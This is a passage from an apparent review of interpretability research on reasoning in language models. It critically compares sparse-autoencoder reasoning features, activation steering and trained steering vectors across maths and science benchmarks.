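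The sparsity penalty can also work against this separation. For example, a word problem might have the activation (4, 1), where the first number stands for figures and the second for inference. Describing it with two separate features gives a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. A single feature along (4, 1) reproduces the activation just as well and gives a penalty of only 4.12, the length of the vector. If figures and inference nearly always occur together in the training text, the penalty favours the merged feature.

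Tests where the true features are known suggest that SAEs often miss them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. For example, they scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore not be something the model uses. Steering can still show what a feature's direction does, however that direction was found.

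### Features that respond to reasoning words

To find the features related to reasoning among tens of thousands, Galichin and colleagues first compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that the model used unusually often and that suggest reflection or doubt. Words of this kind include "perhaps" and "alternatively".

They then scored each feature by how much of its activity fell near these words (from two tokens before to three after) compared with everywhere else. The score favours features that respond to many of the ten words over those that respond to only one. From the 200 highest-scoring features, they picked by hand 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

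They steered with a feature by adding its direction throughout the response, at twice the feature's maximum level. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers and, in brackets, the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
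| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

AIME and MATH-500 are sets of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. Galichin and colleagues highlight a 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the accuracy gain, while feature 16778 produced the longest reasoning and gained only 0.8 points. Feature 61104 did best on AIME while making the reasoning slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't be the only way steering helps.

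The evidence for these gains is weak, though. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the largest improvement was from 16 correct answers to 20. The MATH-500 gains are probably inflated, because the researchers first tried all 46 features on that benchmark and kept the nine that raised the score by at least half a point, plus feature 3942 because it produced short answers. Most of the other features made little difference or lowered the score slightly. The steering results also include no comparison with random features.

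Galichin and colleagues argue that reasoning training creates these features. None of the 46 appeared in an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text, and only 4% appeared after the SAE had also trained on reasoning text. When the SAE had trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 to 60% appeared. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7, which would miss a direction that had rotated between the two models, as Nabi's difference in means did in Qwen3 0.6B.

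### Features that start a chain of thought

The model in these experiments was already writing long chains of thought. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that could start one. They gave six models 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, under two prompts. The direct prompt told the model to answer without explanations, while the chain-of-thought prompt asked it to think step by step. Each feature's score was

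Δz = average level with chain-of-thought prompt − average level with direct prompt

They measured both averages at the first generated token. The questions are the same under both prompts, so the difference between the averages cancels out their topic, length and figures, which confounded Hong and colleagues' comparison of reasoning questions with factual ones. The difference still includes everything that depends on the prompt.

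He et al. then steered with the highest-scoring features one at a time on held-out training questions, and kept those that helped. This left one feature in each of the two Llama models, five in each Qwen3 model and ten in each Gemma 3 model, so a single feature was enough in only two of the six models.

To steer the model, the researchers raised the feature's value before the ReLU by α times its average size, with α between 15 and 70. They decoded the result and added only the change in the SAE's output to the model's activation, to keep the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the model. In effect, this adds a multiple of the feature's direction, as in other steering experiments. They steered only once per answer, as the model produced its first token.

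The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
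| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These gains are far larger than any that Hong and colleagues reported, but the starting point is artificially low because the direct prompt forbids the model to show its work. Steering mostly restores an ability that the prompt had blocked. In models that already had a chain-of-thought prompt, steering changed GSM8K scores by −0.1 to +4.8 points. Steering did bring the Llama models to most of their chain-of-thought accuracy with much less text, which could be useful where long answers are expensive.

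The features also worked on a logic task from Big-Bench Hard (BBH) that requires putting three objects in order. Accuracy rose by 5 to 27 points in five of the models and barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B, which already scored 94%. He et al. had found the features using only maths questions, so the effect isn't confined to arithmetic.

On GPQA, steering changed scores by between −9 and +3 points. A limit on answer length is a more likely explanation than the one He and colleagues suggest, which is that this benchmark depends less on multi-step reasoning. With chain-of-thought prompts, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that nearly all of them reached a limit of about 512. He and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Galichin and colleagues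 had studied, and let it write much longer answers. Steering then raised its GPQA score from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached with a chain-of-thought prompt. The steered answers averaged 3,742 tokens, compared with 105 without steering.

### Written steps and hidden computation

A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. To answer the shrimp problem with its first word, it has to work out the peeling time and the cooking time and add them in one pass. If it first writes that peeling takes 15 minutes, later passes can read the 15 instead of computing it again. A feature that only made the model start writing out a solution would therefore raise its score, even if every pass worked exactly as before. If the feature changed the hidden computation instead, the model would get more answers right before writing any steps.

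Most of the evidence from He and colleagues suggests that the feature triggers written steps. In their example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16. Steering made "Let" the most likely first token, which is a common way to begin a worked solution. When they applied the same steering one step later, most of the effect disappeared, presumably because the model had already begun to state an answer. The feature's level was also almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct (−0.02 under the chain-of-thought prompt and −0.06 under the direct one). They interpret the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode rather than a measure of how well it reasons.

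An easy way to test whether the feature does more than choose an opening is to leave the model unsteered, force its answer to begin with "Let", and see whether accuracy still rises to about 73%. He et al. don't report this test. The result isn't obvious, because later tokens can attend to the steered activation, so steering could keep influencing the answer after the first word.

A test for hidden computation must score the model before it can write any steps. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Fabi, 2025) presents a benchmark of 4,000 problems on which a model indicates its answer by the language of its first token. Steering towards "Let" would break this format, but an experimenter could compare the probabilities of only the permitted first tokens. If steering raised the probability of the correct one, that would be evidence of a change before any written reasoning.

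One gain in the steering study came without longer answers. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with an averaged direction for comparison, its score on the logic task rose from 50.8% to 56.0%, while its answers still averaged three tokens. The gain is about 13 questions out of 250, and a small shift in which option the model tends to choose could produce it. The experiment is worth repeating with more questions and with random vectors.

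Even a clear change in hidden computation would not show that the model had switched from recall to reasoning. A model that answers 24.5% of word problems directly may be calculating the answers in a single pass rather than recalling them. Contrasting the two prompts separates long answers from short ones, and a short answer can come from either recall or calculation.

### How specific the effect is

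He et al. ran several controls that are missing from the work on averaged reasoning directions. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B with randomly chosen SAE features from the same layer, GSM8K accuracy averaged 26.1% over ten runs, compared with 73.3% for the chosen feature and 24.5% without steering. The gain clearly doesn't come from an arbitrary disturbance. A harder control would use features that promote typical opening words for a solution, such as "Let" or "First", since these might work as well as the supposed reasoning feature.

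#### Against an averaged direction

They also compared the features with the difference in means between the two prompts, taken at the last prompt token and tuned separately.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, averaged direction | GSM8K, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% |

He and colleagues conclude that an SAE isolates the reasoning signal more cleanly than an averaged direction does. In Llama, though, the averaged direction achieved 90% of the SAE feature's gain, with answers of about the same length. The comparison also favours the SAE features because the researchers tried many and kept those that improved answers, while each model had only one averaged direction. Choosing the best of several averaged directions, for example from different layers, would make the comparison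 fairer. The results provide little evidence about Hong and colleagues' direction, because that direction comes from a contrast between questions.

#### Removing the features

If the features are needed for reasoning, removing them should make a chain of thought less accurate. He et al. subtracted the contribution of 25 features from Qwen3 4B at every token of the prompt and the answer. Accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic task. The answers stayed long, so the model had not simply gone back to answering directly.

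This shows that writing at length isn't enough for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the 25 features are specific to reasoning. The researchers report no comparison with random features, and a constant disturbance could harm many abilities at once. For example, when Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, the model got worse at mathematical notation and at marking its final answer. Suppressing one feature also made it write longer, more repetitive text. A scoring program could mark a correct solution wrong if it couldn't find the final answer, so reports of suppression experiments should include how often that happens.

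#### Changing the wording

He and colleagues conclude that the feature in Llama 3.1 8B tracks reasoning, and not the phrase "step by step" or a format marked by words like "First" and "Next". Prompts to think carefully, explain the answer or solve the problem carefully all activated the feature, in some cases more strongly than the step-by-step prompt. They also tested a "pseudo-CoT" prompt, which asked the model to restate the problem in a step-by-step format, with words like "First" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything. This prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did.

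The test makes it unlikely that the feature simply detects "First" or "Next". But all the prompts that activated the feature also tell the model to end with a sentence beginning "Therefore, the answer is". The direct prompt lacks this instruction, and so does the pseudo-CoT prompt as the researchers quote it. The feature could be responding to the requested ending, or it could reflect a plan to write a solution, which the restatement prompt would not call for. Adding this instruction to every prompt would separate these possibilities.

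The feature is also less closely linked to chain-of-thought prompts than a trigger should be. He and colleagues recorded its highest level in the first 20 tokens of each answer. This averaged 0.10 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The correlation between prompt and level was 0.14, so the choice of prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation. Strongly steering the feature starts a chain of thought, but ordinary prompts probably start one mainly in other ways.

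The features that respond to the change of prompt also differ between benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the search with GPQA and the logic task, the lists of the top 25 candidates shared only 4 to 11 features with one another. Features found with GPQA still improved performance on GSM8K, so several different features can start written reasoning.

### None of 248 candidates passed a stricter test

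In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to show that candidate features were not really reasoning features. They required a genuine reasoning feature to respond much more to reasoning than to other text, ignore other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and respond in the same way when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic.

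They compared written chains of thought with ordinary web text in 64-token passages, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. For every combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The study has 22 configurations, two of which rank the features by other measures. The configurations cover Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and the DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues used, along with their SAE.

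#### Inserting a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into the web text. In the 14 main configurations, this noticeably raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates. Across all configurations, the range was 43 to 96%. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text.

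The headline range includes effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2 and counts the best of eight ways of inserting the words. Counting only large effects (d of at least 0.8) gives a range of 23 to 66% in the main configurations. The results also vary widely between models, and in Gemma 2 2B only 1 to 2% of the candidates showed a large effect. So word detectors are common among the features this method selects, but in some models they are a minority.

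#### Searching for counterexamples

For candidates that passed this test, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated a feature, then wrote text without reasoning that was intended to activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that were intended not to. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation reached half its highest level on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below a twentieth of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

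The researchers analysed 248 candidates from the main configurations in this way, and another 126 from the additional models and ranking methods. None met their definition. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to first-person planning. It was strongly active on an account of checking car tyres that began "First, I need to determine", but not on an impersonal solution to a division problem.

This is good evidence that the feature tracks a style of writing, but the counterexamples vary in quality. Working out which tyre looks low arguably takes some reasoning. Some of the paraphrases drop most of the original steps, so a feature that tracked reasoning would also respond less to them. For example, one replaces a plan for discussing ethical risks with a statement about where the risks lie. Human judges could check whether each pair differs only in wording.

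The procedure also lacks a positive control. Gemini searches until it finds failures, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly might always fail somewhere. The result of 0 out of 248 would be more persuasive if a feature with a well-established meaning passed the same search.

### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might pick up words like "wait" in place of reasoning. They describe the activation for a piece of reasoning as

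h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a cue shared by every piece of reasoning, and g, which varies randomly over k − 1 other directions, represents the many ways to write the same reasoning. The encoder must encode h with the smallest possible penalty.

In this setting, the best description shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, and the varying part has a typical length of 1 but spreads over 100 directions, so each of its components is about 0.1. With λ/2 = 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varying part's components rarely reach 0.2, so it keeps only about 1% of its squared length on average. The theorem shows that the varying part's share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, if λ and b stay fixed. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, which can keep only a few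 of the many small components.

The proof assumes that the SAE has learned exactly the right directions, that these are at right angles to each other, and that the varying part is spread equally over them. It covers how an SAE represents an activation but not how it learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAEs.

A more important assumption for the question of a reasoning trigger is that, in the model, all reasoning has only the cue in common. Ma and colleagues interpret this cue as something like a recurring word, but the mathematics doesn't require that interpretation. If a model had one stable direction for "start working this out", that direction could be v₁, and the SAE would preserve it easily. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one feature follows a whole chain of thought, but not that one could start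 it.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains an SAE on whole reasoning steps to try to avoid the focus on single words. The SAE's features predict whether a step is correct and coherent, but they also predict its length, so they need the same checks for simple cues.

### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies look for features by contrast, but they contrast different things and ask different things of the result.

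| | He and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Same questions, two prompts | Chains of thought and web text |
| Where they read levels | First generated token | Highest level in a 64-token passage |
| Further selection | Keep features that improve answers when steered | None |
| Models steered | Six in the main tests, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Gemma 3 12B |
| Steering | First token only, mostly with direct prompts | With chain-of-thought prompts |
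| Benchmarks | GSM8K, GPQA, a logic task | AIME 2024, GPQA |
| Test for a reasoning feature | Pushing it starts reasoning | It responds to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else |

Steering results for Gemma 3 12B appear to conflict. Steering by He and colleagues raised the model's GSM8K score by more than 50 points. When Ma and colleagues steered it with each of their top three features, AIME accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

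But Ma and colleagues had already prompted the model for a chain of thought, so a trigger had nothing left to start. With such a prompt, He and colleagues also found little or no benefit. Ma and colleagues added each direction at twice the feature's highest level, seemingly throughout the answer. Two of the GPQA scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that steering disrupted the answers. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and say that steering is not a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

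How the features were selected could explain much of the remaining difference. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished features that respond to patterns in the input from features that influence the output, and found that few do both strongly. In Gemma 2 models, discarding features with little influence on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Ma and colleagues chose features only by the text that activated them, whereas He and colleagues also checked each feature's effect on answers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best to steer.

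Selecting features by their effect on output also has a weakness, because a feature may influence answers by promoting a particular word. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Ma and colleagues look for features that control particular strategies, such as backtracking, and report selecting those that make the associated words more likely. If such a feature makes the model write "wait" and the model then finds a mistake, steering has been useful, but the feature need not represent checking. Something similar could be true of the Llama feature and "Let".

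Ma and colleagues did not test the features that He and colleagues steered. Both studies used Gemma 3 12B, but they took features from different layers. The Llama 3.1 8B feature would probably fail the stricter definition, since it is active mainly at the start of an answer and often barely active even there. It could still start a chain of thought without staying active throughout it, so the two sets of measurements are compatible. The studies disagree about interpretation, because He and colleagues claim that their features are tied to the reasoning itself and not to its wording. Their prompt comparison is too loosely controlled to establish that, and Ma and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt it.

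## What do trained vectors achieve that averaged directions do not?

Trained vectors can raise maths scores far more than Hong and colleagues' averaged direction did, and in several models they match the effect of training every weight. Adding one trained vector at each layer raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on six maths benchmarks from 24.8% to 43.3%, while training every weight raised it to 43.5%. But in some models, much of the gain comes from better answer formatting, less random word choice or a good opening word. A higher maths score alone doesn't show that a model relies less on memory, and these studies were mostly designed to answer other questions.

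### From computing a vector to training one

Hong and colleagues compute their vector by subtraction, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether adding the vector improves answers. Training instead adjusts a vector to improve answers. The vector starts as a list of zeros, and the model's weights stay frozen. An experimenter runs the model on training problems, calculates how a tiny change in each entry of the vector would affect the loss, a measure of error, and moves each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the vector helps on the training problems, but it could do so for any reason.

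Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, is a family of methods of this kind. Liang, Cao and colleagues, in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, give a widely used form, which has two trained vectors per layer:

hₗ = w ⊙ (hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ) + b

The part in brackets is the ordinary activation at layer l. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so w rescales each number in the activation and b shifts it. If every entry of w is one, this is steering with the vector b. A variant called LoReFT makes a low-rank edit, which changes the activation only within a small learned subspace.

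An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and the model has 32 layers, so these methods train very few numbers:

| What the experimenter trains | Numbers trained | Share of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | About 8 billion | 100% |
| ReFT, two vectors per layer | 262,144 | 0.0033% |
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| One vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% |

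The loss can come from written solutions, in which case it measures how unlikely the model finds each next token. The alternative is reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer this way. As in GRPO, each answer's weight in training depends on how its reward r compares with the average reward r̄ for the same problem:

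advantage = r − r̄

If 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

### Averaging over right and wrong answers

Researchers can also use averaging to steer a model towards correct answers. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared activations from examples that a model solved with activations from either examples it got wrong or strings of random characters. They added the resulting vector at the middle layer. Their main results use the first principal component of the differences.

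The gains were modest. Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters improved at completing sentences such as "John gave the groceries to" with the right name. Mistral 7B Instruct improved on bAbI, a set of simple deductions, and on GSM8K. A vector from bAbI raised the GSM8K score by almost the same amount as a vector from GSM8K. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that both vectors capture something about how the model processes reasoning tasks.

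Other explanations are at least as plausible. If the contrast is random characters, both vectors mostly separate readable questions from gibberish, which would explain their similarity. The improvement on GSM8K came at a negative α, which is fine because the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary. But accuracy rose and fell irregularly as α varied from −3 to 3, so the best value could beat the baseline by chance.

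### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues on the same work as the bias-only study, gives average scores on six benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME.

| Model | Untrained | Trained vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
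| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Trained vectors fall clearly short of full training only on the Llama base model. They also transfer between problem sets. In the study's first version, Sinii and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH problems. It scored 48.7% with the vectors and 40.8% with full training.

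The results don't include an averaged direction for comparison, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from training. Averaged directions can also produce large gains when the baseline is artificially low, as a direction taken from the contrast between two prompts did in Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Format and randomness

Some of the starting points here are artificially low too. In the first version, Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K, but the reward required the correct answer inside a LaTeX box, which an untrained base model rarely produces. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.9% for the same untrained model, using a simple question-and-answer prompt and a language model as the grader. The two tests differ in other ways, but roughly 50 of the 73 points may have little to do with solving problems.

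How a model chooses each token also matters. It can sample, which means choosing at random according to the token probabilities, or it can always take the most likely token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports results with both methods for the untrained models, but the trained versions in this table all used sampling.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
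|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, at layer 14 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.0% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Full training adds 14.7 points over the sampled baseline in Llama. Always choosing the most likely token adds 9.8 points without any training, so two thirds of the gain from training could come from the model becoming less random. In Qwen the share is about a third, which leaves a large improvement unexplained. A single trained vector at one middle layer achieves most of that improvement.

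#### The word "To"

The vector at Qwen's last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. Trained alone, it raised the average score from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full training. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer, as in "To solve this problem".

Sinii and colleagues then ended each prompt with "To" instead of steering the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and roughly a third of the gain from full training. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

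Vectors at earlier layers do more than this, but it is less clear how. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer promotes words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too soon. It also promotes symbols that start comments in Python code. The vector works mostly through the MLP and leaves the attention pattern almost unchanged.

The trained vectors also give little support to the idea of a single reasoning direction. When Sinii and colleagues added a vector at an early layer, the shift it caused soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors they had trained at later layers. Just before the output, however, the shifts from different layers pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 for all layers but the last. So different vectors can change the model's output in similar ways.

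#### Use in related models

Trained vectors often keep part of their effect in a related model. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of the same model. Vectors from the base version gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from its own vectors in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 7B, vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned version worse.

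In a similar test of a computed direction, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a probe direction controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning-trained sibling. The property and method they studied differ too much from those in the earlier test for a direct comparison, but both results suggest measuring a direction's effect again after any further training.

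### Training on written solutions can make arithmetic worse

Training a vector doesn't always improve a model's performance. Liang and colleagues used written maths solutions to train several methods on models that were already good at maths, and the standard ReFT methods mostly lowered the models' scores.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 |
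|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 87.3% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 82.0% |
| Scaling and shifting (w and b) | 82.9% | 58.1% | 87.9% | 54.2% |
| LoReFT | 84.1% | 42.6% | 87.1% | 72.4% |
| BREP | 91.6% | 63.5% | 95.3% | 82.6% |

They found two causes. The first is that the ReFT model starts its solutions poorly. When it wrote the first 64 tokens of the answers to 100 GSM8K problems and the original model finished them, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 38.3% in a Llama model and from 73.0% to 43.0% in a Qwen model.

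The other cause is that the vector can distort numbers. Models encode the size of a number roughly along a direction, so a vector with a component along that direction makes every number look slightly larger or smaller to the model. In one example, steering along this direction changed the answer to 1234 + 4321 from 5555 to 5560. Errors such as confusing or forgetting figures made up 18% of the ReFT model's mistakes, so this is the smaller problem.

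Liang and colleagues' method, BREP, trains its vector on only the first tokens of each solution, steers only the first tokens of the answer, and keeps the vector's length near a target. It raised the scores in the table by 0.2 to 4.3 points.

Averaged directions could damage numbers too. If Hong and colleagues' vector has a component along the number direction, adding or subtracting it could cause arithmetic errors, especially on GSM-Symbolic. Measuring the angle between the two directions would be an easy way to check for this component.

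Reinforcement learning may avoid some of these problems because the model learns from its own solutions rather than imitating someone else's. The studies don't establish this, since they also differ in models, training problems and starting scores.

### One vector for each reasoning behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a base model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, and a reasoning-trained version of the same model decides only when to steer it and towards what.

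#### Sorting sentences into types

The researchers first sorted the sentences in chains of thought by type. Reasoning-trained models answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers averaged the activations within each of about 430,000 sentences. They then trained a Top-K SAE with a dictionary of only 5 to 50 features, at most three of them active per sentence. With so few features, each has to represent a broad type of sentence. A language model named the types from examples, and the final lists have 5 to 15 types for each reasoning model, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

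The types are fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one SAE from five random starting points, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs. A person who labelled that model's 15 types without seeing the generated names agreed with them fully on 8 and partly on another 6.

Some of these reasoning behaviours are forms of recall. One model's list includes "Background Knowledge Statements" and "Stating Known Equations", which covers sentences that retrieve an established formula. In another model, "Recall of Standard Equations" accounts for 16% of the steered tokens on MATH-500. Better use of these behaviours would raise scores by improving recall, so the hybrid can't be interpreted as a shift away from recall.

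#### Training the vectors

To train the vectors, the researchers fed the reasoning-trained model's solutions to the base model and marked each point where the base model would have chosen a different next token. The SAE gave the type of reasoning, c, at each of these points. They then fitted one vector per type, V_c, together with a small network that sets the strength α from the base model's activation:

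h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the steered base model assigns to the token the reasoning-trained model generated. The vectors are therefore trained to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning-trained model's text.

When the hybrid solves a new problem, both models predict each next token. If the predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the SAE identifies the type from the reasoning-trained model's activation, and the base model generates the token with V_c added.

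#### How much of the gap the hybrid closes

The share of the gap recovered is

(hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning-trained score − base score)

For Qwen2.5 32B on GSM8K this is (95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5), or 94%. The next table gives the scores of the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning-trained model, in that order, for six of the nine pairs. Distillation here means training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

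| Base model | Reasoning training | GSM8K | Recovered | MATH-500 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0, 43.2, 47.0 | 83% | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9, 68.1, 74.7 | 71% | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5, 90.7, 93.4 | 88% | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 | 94% | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 60% |
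| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 45.6, 44.0, 94.3 | −3% | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 | 32% | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 15% |

The four pairs with reinforcement learning recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but that figure seems to include QwQ 32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%.

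Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new kinds of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly organises those the base model already has. The two rows for Qwen2.5 32B are the best evidence for a difference, because they share a base model and the two reasoning-trained models score almost the same. But a distilled model also copies DeepSeek-R1's style, which may be far from the base model's. A handful of vectors might fail to reproduce that style even if the base model could do the reasoning. They accept that limits in how they fit the vectors could explain the low recovery.

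#### Controls

The study has better controls than most work on averaged directions. For the 1.5B and 32B pairs with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500 together. When the vector at each point came from a randomly chosen type, recovery fell to between 20 and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random points recovered 28% in the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

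So the gain depends on which vector is applied and when, and doesn't come from an arbitrary disturbance. The random vectors were at a disadvantage, though, because the network that sets the strength had learned to work with the trained ones. Fitting a single vector to all the points, regardless of type, would be a stricter test of whether the types of reasoning matter.

### Do base models already know how to reason?

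Venhoff and colleagues claim in their title that base models already know how to reason, and Sinii and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their vectors. Whether they are right depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. There is good evidence, at least on the easier problems, that a base model can carry out each step of a solution and can sometimes produce a whole solution unaided. The evidence that it can reliably choose the right steps by itself is weak.

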